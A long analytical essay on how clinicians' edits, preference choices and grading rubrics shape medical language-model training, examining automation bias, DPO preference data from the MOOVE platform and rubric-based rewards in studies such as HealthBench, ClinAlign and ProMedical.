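The main objection to having clinicians correct machine drafts is that people overlook mistakes in fluent text. In the closest test of this, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

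PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, for each of four faulty AI drafts, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed the error. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

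Biro's study had no group that answered without drafts, so it cannot show how many of the urgent cases those doctors would have missed anyway. Randomised trials can separate such misses from errors caused by the AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors each diagnosed six hypothetical patients with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half received its normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

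The doctors given normal advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given altered advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with unaltered advice, it lost about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, whereas a dataset reviewer cannot choose to ignore the draft.

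Wrong machine suggestions mislead experienced clinicians too, though less than inexperienced ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

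Whether a written explanation protects the reviewer is less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice, and another in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. But the radiology study *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians corrected more of a model's errors when it explained its reasoning. An explanation gives the reviewer more steps to check but also more reasons to be persuaded, so its effect probably depends on whether the reviewer checks the steps.

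None of these experiments involved reviewing a training set. A dataset reviewer might catch more errors than the doctors in Biro's study, who were answering messages and checked for errors only as part of that job. Her main task is to find faults, and she can use a rubric and send doubtful items to a colleague. But she might also miss more, because she may read ninety items a day about fictional patients, some of them outside her specialty. The planted errors were also unusually frequent, at 22% of drafts in Biro's study and half the cases in the Pakistani trial. In a dataset with fewer errors, the reviewer would go longer between them, and her attention would probably drift more.

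A better guide to dedicated checking is Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*. Two doctors read 569 clinical notes, each of which was either correct or contained one planted error, and their only task was to find and correct the errors. Their catch rates varied by type:

| Type of error | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 72% |
| Next step in management | 83% | 69% |
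| Treatment | 72% | 73% |
| Drug therapy | 80% | 82% |
| Organism causing an infection | 73% | 43% |

These figures slightly overstate how well the doctors did, because they count a faulty note as caught if the doctor said it contained an error anywhere. For management errors, Doctor 1 flagged 83% of the faulty notes but identified the right sentence in only 60%. Still, both doctors did far better than the doctors in Biro's study. Reviewers may catch around 70% of errors when they know their job is to find them, but closer to a third when they treat the job as approving drafts.

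### When the draft is better than the editor

Editing also becomes less useful as models improve. In 2025, as part of its work on HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians write answers to health conversations, either unaided or starting from models' answers, and scored the results with rubrics. Physicians improved on the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models but, on average, not on those of its April 2025 models. Physicians writing unaided scored lowest.

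Rubric scores tend to reward completeness. The surgeons in India mostly edited by cutting, and cutting a long answer can lower its score even if the patient understands the shorter version better. An average can also hide a few corrections of dangerous advice among many edits that made no difference or lowered the score. But the result is consistent with research on diagnosis. *AI Consilium* reports that doctors in a 2026 randomised trial did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's output first or second, but doctors using AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

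*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how this happens. 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw answers with citations from a model called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

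If a developer had used those final choices as reference labels, the physicians would have corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, about a third, similar to the catch rate in Biro's study. But they would also have replaced 67 of its 644 right answers with wrong ones, so letting a single reviewer overwrite any answer would have made this dataset worse.

These results don't show that clinicians should stop reading drafts. The 31 repairs might matter more than the 67 new errors if the repairs concerned melanoma and the new errors concerned mild rashes, but the study doesn't report which conditions they involved. Still, asking one clinician to rewrite everything makes less sense once the model is right more often than she is. She is more useful marking where she disagrees with the model, with someone else deciding who is right.

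### Answering first

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to ask for the reviewer's answer before showing the draft. Writing a full answer would take as much work as starting without a draft, but the reviewer can enter only the key decision. In the gabapentin case, she would see the question, type "700 mg a day at most", and only then see a draft that allows 1,800 mg. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) applied a similar idea to MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, by having models recompute its labels.

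People who answer before seeing an AI's answer sometimes still abandon a correct answer afterwards. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were right and CORA wrong in 48 cases, and the physicians kept their own answer in only 31 of them (64.6%). They kept it in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar pattern among medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. After seeing AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across a clinically important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes were for the worse.

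The developer should therefore keep the reviewer's first answer and send the item to adjudication whenever that answer differs from the draft, whatever the reviewer decides later. In the CORA study, this rule would have caught at least 48 of the 92 wrong answers instead of 31. It would also have sent at least 219 of the 736 cases (about 30%) to an adjudicator, including 171 in which CORA was right. That would take a lot of expert time, but much less than a second review of every case.

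Warnings can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the 95% interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one worked.

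### Planted errors and second readers

A developer can estimate the share of errors a reviewer misses by planting some. The developer introduces errors into some correct items, mixes them in with the rest, counts how many the reviewer catches, and restores the originals before training. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. If she catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%.

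The catch rate also helps estimate how many items in an audit are faulty, including those the reviewer missed. If a reviewer with a 70% catch rate correctly rejects 10 of 60 items, the sample probably contains about 14 faulty ones. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. A reviewer who catches a misspelled drug name may still miss that a case never mentions kidney function, so some of the planted errors should be omissions.

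A second reader catches some of what the first one misses. If each reader catches a share *c* of the errors, and they miss errors independently of each other, then

share caught by at least one = 1 − (1 − c)²

With *c* = 0.7, each reader misses 30%, both miss 9%, and together they catch 91%. A third reader would raise this to 97%. At the one-third catch rate from Biro's study, two readers would catch only 56%, and it would take six to reach 91%. It is therefore better to improve the conditions of review before adding more people.

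Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 20% of the errors are invisible to both readers, perhaps because both learned the same outdated rule. If each still catches 70% overall, each must be catching 87.5% of the visible ones. Then

share caught by at least one = 0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) ≈ 79%

The second reader has added 9 points instead of 21. In the extreme case, where both miss exactly the same errors, she adds nothing.

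Two doctors missed the same planted error in one of the notes in *MEDEC*. A 50-year-old woman had heartburn, anaemia and a racing pulse, and the correct next step was to refer her for an endoscopy. The planted error replaced the referral with a stool test for hidden blood. One doctor marked the note as correct. The other flagged an error, but objected to the follow-up of an earlier cervical biopsy. A rule that only counted flags would have recorded the second doctor as finding the planted error.

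Two readers who see the same draft share another source of error because it biases both in the same direction. Requiring two clinicians to agree, as Ding's team did, offers less protection if both have read the same persuasive explanation or if the second can see the first one's verdict. Developers can reduce shared errors by pairing people with different training, such as a pharmacist and a nephrologist for the gabapentin question, and by having one of them answer without seeing the draft.

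## Ranking answers by preference

A pharmacist can rank two replies to the gabapentin question without writing anything, and developers use each choice to adjust the model slightly. Whether this makes the model safer depends on how much of the pharmacist's judgment those adjustments preserve.

### From a choice to a loss

Most preference training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

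P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

Developers used to fit a separate model to these scores and then apply reinforcement learning to raise them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, usually called DPO, that trains the language model on the choices themselves. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Suppose a model should earn high scores but pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. The best possible model would then give answer *y* to question *x* with probability

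π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, called the reference model. β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Solving for the score gives

r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

So an answer's score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the reference model was. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

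loss = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The winning answer is y_w, the losing answer is y_l, and π_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ.

Suppose the pharmacist prefers an answer of 300 mg once daily to one that gives the standard schedule, and β is 0.1. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the model is twice as likely to give the 300 mg answer as it was before, and half as likely to give the other. The expression in brackets is then 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.139. Applying σ gives 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626.

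The loss would also be 0.626 if the correct answer had become half as likely and the wrong one an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. A model can therefore improve on this measure while becoming less likely to give the correct dose and more likely to give some third answer.

The formula doesn't include the reason an answer won. One pharmacist might choose the 300 mg answer for its dose and another for its tidy layout, but both choices would produce the same y_w and y_l. Training can reduce the loss by favouring any feature that separates the two texts, so over thousands of comparisons the model learns whatever winning answers tend to have in common, which could be correct doses, greater length or more headings. A narrow preference also counts as much as a strong one.

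The comparison is also relative, so the preferred answer can still be unsafe. If both answers recommend an overdose of 1,800 mg a day to the woman with failing kidneys, the pharmacist may still prefer the clearer one, and training then favours it. Some projects avoid this by asking for an absolute verdict. In *MedGo* (Zhang and An, 2024), doctors labelled about 10,000 answers from a Chinese medical model "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and these labels were used in DPO. The finished model scored 78.6% on the team's clinical questions, against 65.3% for the model it started from, but it had also had further pretraining and fine-tuning, so the labels' contribution is unknown. Other developers also collect the reasons for a judgement. *ClinAlign* contains 7,034 preference examples with criteria that doctors edited.

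### The MOOVE platform

Researchers need each clinician to both choose between answers and rate their safety to find out whether clinicians prefer safer answers. MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform that the Meditron researchers use, collects both the choices and the ratings. The abstract of a talk at Applied ML Days, a Swiss AI conference, describes MOOVE as crowdsourced expert evaluation with incentives for taking part.

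Clinicians write vignettes for the platform, often with a trap in them. They then read two models' answers, without knowing which model wrote each one, and choose the better answer. They also score each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. A score of +2 means the answer is strong, 0 means it is mixed, −1 means it has notable problems, such as leaving out an important constraint, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading.

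CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, has already used clinicians' evaluations from the MOOVE platform to adjust a model with 70 billion parameters.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 of the platform's comparisons of answers from 13 models, made by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The 9,236 questions covered 76 specialties, and about 42% resembled patient cases. The paper concludes that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. A shorter workshop version, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, had reached much the same conclusion from 18,685 comparisons.

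### How often the preferred answer is the safer one

The best evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, in which the clinician had also rated both answers. Both answers in each pair respond to the same question, so differences in question difficulty cannot distort the result. Elhassan and colleagues report how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one on each criterion, and how often it scored no higher. Readers can calculate from these figures how often the two answers tied and how often the chosen one scored higher.

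| Criterion | Comparisons | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

The chosen answer was safer in 54.0% of comparisons, equally safe in 42.0%, and less safe in 4.0%. The 46.0% figure emphasised in the paper combines the last two groups, but a clinician who thinks two answers are equally safe has to choose on some other ground. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). If they had ignored safety, the less safe answer would have won in about 29% of comparisons instead of 4.0%.

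The ties are more worrying if both answers were bad than if both were good, and the published rates do not separate these cases. The harmlessness scores in the paper's main table allow a rough estimate. Averaged across the models, clinicians gave about 13% of answers a failing score of −1 or −2. If the same was true of the answers in these comparisons, both answers failed in at most 13% of comparisons. At least 29 of the 42 percentage points would then be ties between two answers that nobody had marked as harmful.

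That limit depends on failure rates that the paper reports inconsistently. A separate table gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short questions and 37% for long ones, but no model in the main table fails more than 18.0% of the time. If the higher rates are right, many more of the ties could be between two harmful answers.

In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any available safety criterion. This figure is more useful than the 46.0% because it excludes cases where the answers were equally harmless but the chosen one was more accurate. The choices in that 19.8% can still be sensible. If two answers both give the right gabapentin dose and mention the patient's kidneys, a clinician has good reason to prefer the one a 74-year-old could follow.

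The ratings may also make clinicians' choices look more consistent with safety than they are. The same person chose the preferred answer and scored both, and people who like something overall tend to rate it generously on every point (the halo effect). A clinician drawn to a fluent answer might score it higher for harmlessness without checking the dose. Scores from a second clinician who had not seen the choice would be a stronger test.

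For a developer using DPO, these figures mean that a small share of comparisons, about 200 of the 5,162, would push the model towards an answer the clinician considered less safe. The published rates do not show whether those answers were slightly worse or included dangerous doses. Another 42% would push the model just as strongly in a direction unrelated to harmlessness, according to the clinician's scores.

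### What else clinicians prefer

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features of the answers predict the winner. They fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of each outcome from the differences between two answers. One used the scores for accuracy and harmlessness. Another used what they call surface features, namely the answer's length and its scores for clarity and completeness. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

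pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model) / (log-likelihood of guessing)

A value of 0 means the regression does no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it predicts every choice with certainty. A more intuitive way to read the results is as the probability that the regression gave to the actual winner, on geometric average:

| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Probability given to the actual winner |
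|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | 0 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All features | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper concludes that surface features outweigh safety, but the difference between 73% and 75% is small. The two groups of features also overlap a great deal, since combining them helped far less than would be expected if they carried entirely separate information. Clinicians evidently often found the same answers accurate, harmless, clear and complete, and the regressions cannot show which of these qualities determined their choices.

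It is also questionable to call completeness a surface feature. An answer that gives the gabapentin dose without warning about drowsiness is incomplete, and an elderly patient could fall. An unclear answer can also be dangerous if the patient misreads a daily total as the amount to take three times a day. Of the three features, only length is clearly superficial. The paper finds that winning answers tended to be longer, but it does not report how well length alone predicts choices.

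*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied style more directly. On its platform, 357 clinicians submitted their own questions and made 1,571 choices between the answers of 12 models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Once the analysis accounted for which models had written the answers and for other features of style, length no longer had a significant effect, but bold text and lists did. The models' ratings with and without this adjustment correlated at 0.96.

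This makes it less likely that a model can rank higher with clinicians through formatting alone. MedArena collected no safety ratings, so it is unclear whether the preferred answers were safer. Clinicians gave a reason for their choice in 153 cases, mentioning depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. Detail can include the adjustment for kidney function that makes an answer safe, but it can also include background that doesn't affect safety, such as the history of the drug.

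*Preferred, Not Safer* found that whether an answer refused to help or told the patient to seek care was almost unrelated to which answer raters preferred (pseudo-R² 0.0002). This is reassuring for developers who worry that raters punish cautious answers, which would teach models to sound confident. However, refusals and advice to seek care were uncommon, and the study identified them with simple text-matching rules, so it could have missed a real effect.

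### Comparing whole models

The Bradley–Terry formula can also rank models, by giving each model one score based on all its wins and losses. Elhassan and colleagues compared these scores with the share of ratings at −1 or below. Their abstract mentions 13 models, but the table has 12:

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Also tested on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
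| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | no |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | no |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | yes |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | no |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | yes |
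| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | no |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | yes |

Clinicians liked gpt-oss-120b, MeditronFO's teacher, best, but it also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, at 18.0%. The paper contrasts this with the 7.2% rate of "a more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model came second in the preference ranking, and its confidence interval overlapped with that of gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-Chat, which came third, had the fewest harmlessness failures.

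In the table, the correlation between how strongly clinicians preferred a model and its failure rate is about −0.06, which is practically no relationship. If clinicians' preferences tracked safety closely, the correlation would be strongly negative. The paper prints −0.61 next to its graph of the same two quantities, but the table does not reproduce that number. Twelve models are too few to settle whether clinicians prefer safer models, because the 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

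The models did not all answer the same questions either. Five of them also had to interpret images, mostly recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs). Clinicians gave a failing score for accuracy or harmlessness to 89.9% of the answers in the ECG category. These five models have harmlessness failure rates between 14.9% and 17.7%, partly because their tasks were harder. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against reading the table as a direct comparison.

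The table still gives hospitals a good reason not to choose a model by its preference ranking. But it is weak evidence about preference training, which depends on which of two answers to the same question is preferred. The 5,168 rated comparisons are much more informative about this. They suggest that clinicians' choices are a fairly good guide to safety when one answer is visibly safer, but no guide when both are equally dangerous.

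### Letting safety ratings overrule the choice

*Preferred, Not Safer* uses clinicians' ratings to correct their choices. If a clinician prefers answer A but scores answer B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers count B as the winner and recalculate the ranking. In a DPO dataset, this would mean swapping y_w and y_l. For example, a doctor might prefer a well-organised answer that gives the standard gabapentin schedule but rate a plainer answer that recommends 300 mg a day as less harmful. After the swap, training would favour the plainer answer.

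In the 5,168 rated comparisons, the rule would change between 4% and about 6% of the winners, depending on how much the harmlessness and accuracy contradictions overlap. It would not change ties, including those between two harmful answers. If both gabapentin answers recommended an overdose and scored −2, the clearer one would still win.

The rule could also introduce faults. Suppose the preferred answer gives the right dose and scores +1 for harmlessness and +2 for accuracy. The other answer only tells the woman to ask her pharmacist, and scores +2 for harmlessness and 0 for accuracy. The rule would choose the second answer because it is slightly ahead on harmlessness, even though it scores much lower on accuracy. A model trained on many such pairs might learn to avoid answering. Overturning a choice only when the preferred answer has a failing score would prevent this.

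Elhassan and colleagues used the adjusted choices only to rank existing models, not to train one, so their paper offers no evidence that the override makes a model's advice safer. The new ranking doesn't validate the method either, because it is built from the same ratings that define what counts as safe. CHUV's model did learn from MOOVE evaluations, but CHUV's description of it mentions no such override.

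Related projects have treated safety as a separate training goal. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* combined 103,000 medical preferences, ranked by GPT-4 rather than by clinicians, with about 16,800 examples chosen for safety. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) trained for several objectives at once. Clinicians then used seven criteria to compare pairs of answers to 100 patient questions.

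A developer with MOOVE's data could do more than swap winners. When both answers get failing scores, a clinician could write a correct one to use as y_w, with either failed answer as y_l. When both are equally safe, the developer could keep the clinician's preference, or label the pair a tie and use a version of the loss that handles ties, such as the one in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024).

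To test any of these changes, the developer would train one model on the original choices and another on the adjusted ones, keep everything else the same, and count how often each gives harmful advice. The swap alone affects only about one comparison in twenty, so the difference might be small, and the test would need many questions where a wrong answer does serious harm.

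## Writing grading criteria for training

A rubric with weighted criteria, unlike a choice between two answers, can make a dangerous error count for more than an untidy layout. How much this improves safety depends on who writes the criteria, how accurately a machine applies them and how the points are combined.

### How points become a reward

Suppose the woman with kidney disease has been taking the standard gabapentin schedule for a week. One night her daughter tells a chatbot that her mother is hard to wake and breathing slowly. The drug has probably built up in her body, and she needs an ambulance. A doctor might write this rubric:

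| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the daughter to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Tells her not to give another dose | +3 |
| Explains that failing kidneys clear gabapentin too slowly | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Sets out the explanation under clear headings | +1 |
| Acknowledges that the daughter is frightened | +1 |
| Advises waiting until morning | −8 |

An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, turn such verdicts into a reward with this formula:

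reward = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points), limited to between 0 and 1

The positive points add up to 20. A curt reply, "Call an ambulance now and don't give her any more gabapentin", earns 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 points, a reward of 0.75. A warm, well-organised reply explains the problem and advises stopping the drug, but suggests ringing the doctor in the morning. It meets every positive criterion except the emergency referral and earns 10 − 8 = 2 points, a reward of 0.10. The three style criteria are worth only 4 points together, so they cannot make up for the missing referral.

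Many developers then use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn 0.75, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.10, the mean is 0.35 and the advantages are about 1.5, 0.4, −0.9 and −0.9. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely.

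As with preference data, answers are compared only with each other, so if all four advise waiting until morning, training can still favour the most polished one. The reward also cannot fall below 0, so a bad answer with −8 points gets the same reward as one with −1.

### HealthBench and its physicians

Medical developers took this format largely from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. A group of 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and most criteria apply to a single conversation. OpenAI also used 34 "consensus criteria", which several physicians had checked. These cover behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as sending people to emergency care when they need it.

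GPT-4.1 does the grading. OpenAI compared its verdicts on the consensus criteria with physicians' verdicts using macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even if one is much more common. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. By the same measure, it matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of the test's seven themes. The comparison covered only the consensus criteria, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

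A developer could also use a rubric to write example answers and fine-tune on those, but this worked poorly in two projects. *ClinAlign* used GPT-5.1 to write 9,000 answers to satisfy the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions. After fine-tuning, a small model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement. In *CLR-voyance*, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on reference answers lowered its rubric score from 75.3% to 52.4%, while training it with rubric rewards raised the score to 78.0%. That comparison favoured rubric rewards because the reference answers were short and the rubrics rewarded completeness.

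### Rubrics before and after doctors edit them

*ClinAlign* is the most direct test of whether doctors' editing helps, because it trained the same model on rubrics from before and after the edits. It started with 7,034 medical questions from public collections, each with a pair of answers. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair and were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs. GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria that would explain each majority choice.

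One physician then flagged wrong, vague or missing criteria, and a second checked the changes. If they disagreed, they reviewed the rubric again. Reviewers agreed on 75.3% of rubrics in the first round, 15.4% in the second and the rest in the third. A total of 111 physicians took part. GPT-5.1 put the approved criteria into a standard format.

The team also grouped similar criteria and, with physicians, condensed them into 119 general principles. Which principles apply depends on the urgency of the question, how much information is missing, whether the user is a professional, and the task. For a possible emergency, one principle is that the response should give ordered next steps and state clearly when and where to seek care. GPT-5.1 could then classify a new question, look up the matching principles (about 23 on average), and turn them into criteria without a doctor.

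The developers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general model, with GRPO. Qwen3-32B acted as the judge. The scores below are percentages:

| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Machine-drafted rubrics | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Doctor-edited rubrics | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
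| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, plus 16,872 questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The doctors' edits added 4.1 points on HealthBench and 6.9 on medical reasoning. On HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations, training on the draft rubrics alone produced 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained. On safety and ethics, the model trained on edited rubrics scored 3.6 points lower than the one trained on drafts. This is the paper's only separate safety score, and it is evidence against the paper's claim that doctors' supervision made triage and other safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

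The 3.6-point difference and the gains could both be noise, since the results include no confidence intervals or repeated runs. The test also measures only the value of editing, because GPT-5.1 wrote even the "unedited" drafts to explain preferences that physicians had chosen. Rubrics drafted without those preferences might have done worse.

The model may not have been trained on most of the doctors' work. Training usually stopped within 20 steps because the scores no longer improved. If each step used 64 questions, 20 steps covered at most 1,280 of the 7,034 questions. But in a separate experiment, training on more questions worked better than repeating fewer questions for the same amount of computation. Principles make it practical to use more questions, though doctors no longer see the criteria for each one.

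### Making safety a veto

Adding up points always allows some trade between safety and other qualities. A doctor who gave the ambulance only 3 points and a long list of minor virtues 1 point each could end up rewarding the wrong reply. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, prevent this by counting safety violations separately:

reward = min(P + αE, 1 + β) − λV

*P* is the weighted share of essential criteria that the answer meets, from 0 to 1. *E* is the number of bonus criteria it meets, for qualities such as empathy, and *V* is the number of safety violations. The constants α and β set how much the bonuses can add, and λ must be at least 1 + β. If β is 0.2, an answer can gain at most 1.2 from the criteria it meets, and a single violation subtracts at least 1.2. The warm reply that leaves the woman at home until morning therefore cannot score above 0.

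An evasive reply with no useful content and no violation also earns 0, so a veto could train a model to avoid answering if the judge often flagged violations that were not there. The veto also fails whenever the judge misses a real violation. On the team's test set, 91.5% of the violations flagged by its reward model were real, and the reward model found 86.8% of all violations, so about one in eight would have gone unpenalized.

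Doctors contributed to ProMedical mainly by improving the rubrics that a model generated. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics for 50,000 training examples. In each round, medical professionals corrected a batch of 500, and the corrected rubrics became examples for the next round. By the end, 96.4% of the drafts passed expert review. GPT-4.1 applied the criteria, agreeing with experts 93.2% of the time. Licensed physicians also labelled a separate test set of 795 items.

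The team used these data to train the reward model, which guided GRPO training of Qwen3-8B. According to the abstract, the resulting model gained 22.3 points in accuracy and 21.7 in safety. But these figures match the reward model's lead over the original Qwen3-8B when both act as judges (86.55% against 64.30% overall, and 87.39% against 65.64% on safety), so they are probably gains in grading answers, not in writing them. The trained Qwen3-8B did outperform versions trained with other reward signals on both HealthBench and the team's own test.

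In ProMedical's most direct test of the rubrics, Geng and colleagues relabelled an existing preference dataset with rubrics from their method and from two others, then trained a model on each set of labels. The model trained on their labels scored 81.9%, compared with 80.9% and 79.0% for the other two methods and 80.5% for the original labels. The methods also differ in ways other than the doctors' corrections, so this small advantage cannot be credited to the doctors alone.

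### Criteria drawn from what happened next

*CLR-voyance* uses hospital records to decide what a good answer should contain. The developers split each admission record in the MIMIC-IV database at a point during the stay. The model in training receives only the events before that point and must answer a question, such as whether a drug's dose needs changing. Another language model, which is also given the later events, writes the question, a reference answer and a rubric with points from −10 to +10.

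Basing the criteria on actual care assumes that the care was right. The developers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, but patients can still recover after a poor decision, and the treatment their doctors chose may have been one of several good options.

In *CLR-voyance*, four physicians working in two pairs checked the rubrics for 230 cases. They judged 89% of the criteria suitable, reworded 1.5% and added 1.2%. The orthopaedic surgeons accepted 83%, and the family doctors accepted 94%. The physicians then graded the trained model's answers. The judge's grades matched theirs on 76.7% of criteria. The kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42. This is conventionally called moderate, although the paper calls it substantial. The paper does not compare training on corrected and uncorrected rubrics, so it cannot show whether removing the unsuitable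 11% would have improved the model.

The final model scored 84.9% on the team's own test, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. Rubric training produced the smaller part of the improvement, raising Qwen3-8B from 75.3% to 78.0%. The other 7 points came from merging the trained parameters with the original ones, a technique for recovering general abilities lost in specialised training.

### Testing a rubric before using it

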